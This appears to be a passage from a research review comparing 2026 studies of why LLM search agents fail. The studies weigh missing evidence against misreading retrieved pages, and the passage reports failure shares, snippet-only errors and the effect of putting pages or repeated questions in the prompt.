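Two studies of search agents from August 2026 disagree in the same way, even though some of the same models appear in both. Neither is limited to time-dependent questions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, tested six open-weight models on 830 difficult questions, with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked the evidence. For five of the six, 51.6% to 64.1% of errors occurred when the model never retrieved a gold document. On the open web, where a language model judged the evidence, the share was 68 to 88%. On the 366 questions where some models found gold evidence and others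 didn't, those that found it were right 73.8% of the time and those that missed it 2.2%.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models and attributed only 22.8% of them to missing evidence. More often, the model had settled on the wrong candidate answer or ignored a condition in the question.

| Errors examined | Share put down to search (%) | Can an error count twice? |
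|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on TREK | 27.8 | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on TREK | 23.1 | yes |
| Six chatbots on same-day news | 71.5 | no |
| Six agents, fixed document collection | 48.0 to 64.1 | no |
| Eight agents, five benchmarks | 22.8 | no |

Much of the gap between the two agent studies probably comes from how they count failures. An agent that commits too early to a wrong candidate may never look for the page that would prove the right one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues would count this as a search failure because no gold document turned up. Liang and colleagues labelled the earliest error that sent the run wrong, which could be the hasty choice. They also kept only failures whose cause was visible in the run's record, which may have excluded some searches that found nothing. The exact text of the correct answer appeared in the retrieved pages in only 25.0% of their failures, so missing evidence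 was surely more common than the 22.8% figure implies.

The quality of the search matters too. Hu and colleagues traced failures only for two of the strongest models, both using OpenAI's search. When one of them, GPT-5.4, used Brave, Tavily or Firecrawl instead, it saw no supporting evidence for most of its SealQA questions. Liang and colleagues similarly found that missing evidence caused 29 to 33% of failures among agents that made few searches, and 16 to 19% among those that searched most. As search improves, reading errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and retrieving more pages can't fix them.

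For single facts, both steps now work well in newer models. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, scored 23.3% on a set of them from memory. With its own web search, it correctly answered 93.5% of the direct questions, excluding those it declined. Six open-weight set-ups scored between 85.8% and 95.4% with a fixed list of search results. Newer models still often get harder questions about recent events wrong. Liang and colleagues report that Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 34.0% on LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that depend on newly published facts. A second attempt at the failed questions raised its score to 40.0%.

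Luna made errors when it searched but didn't read the pages it found. Asked on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Across the models with the fixed list, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

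Walters and colleagues then put the page directly in the prompt. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the page in the results, it endorsed an outdated claim about sport in 14 of 50 cases. With the page in the prompt, it did so in none. Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. TREK's counts wouldn't include this kind of failure as a reading failure, because the reruns tell the model to open the pages, which would make the mistake disappear.

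Long prompts cause a similar problem, because an agent's question comes first and everything it reads comes after it. When Walters and colleagues repeated the full question after each page a model opened, the models corrected 41 of 157 failures on a task that required spotting the outdated line in a list of facts. This is easy to try, although nearly three quarters of the failures remained.
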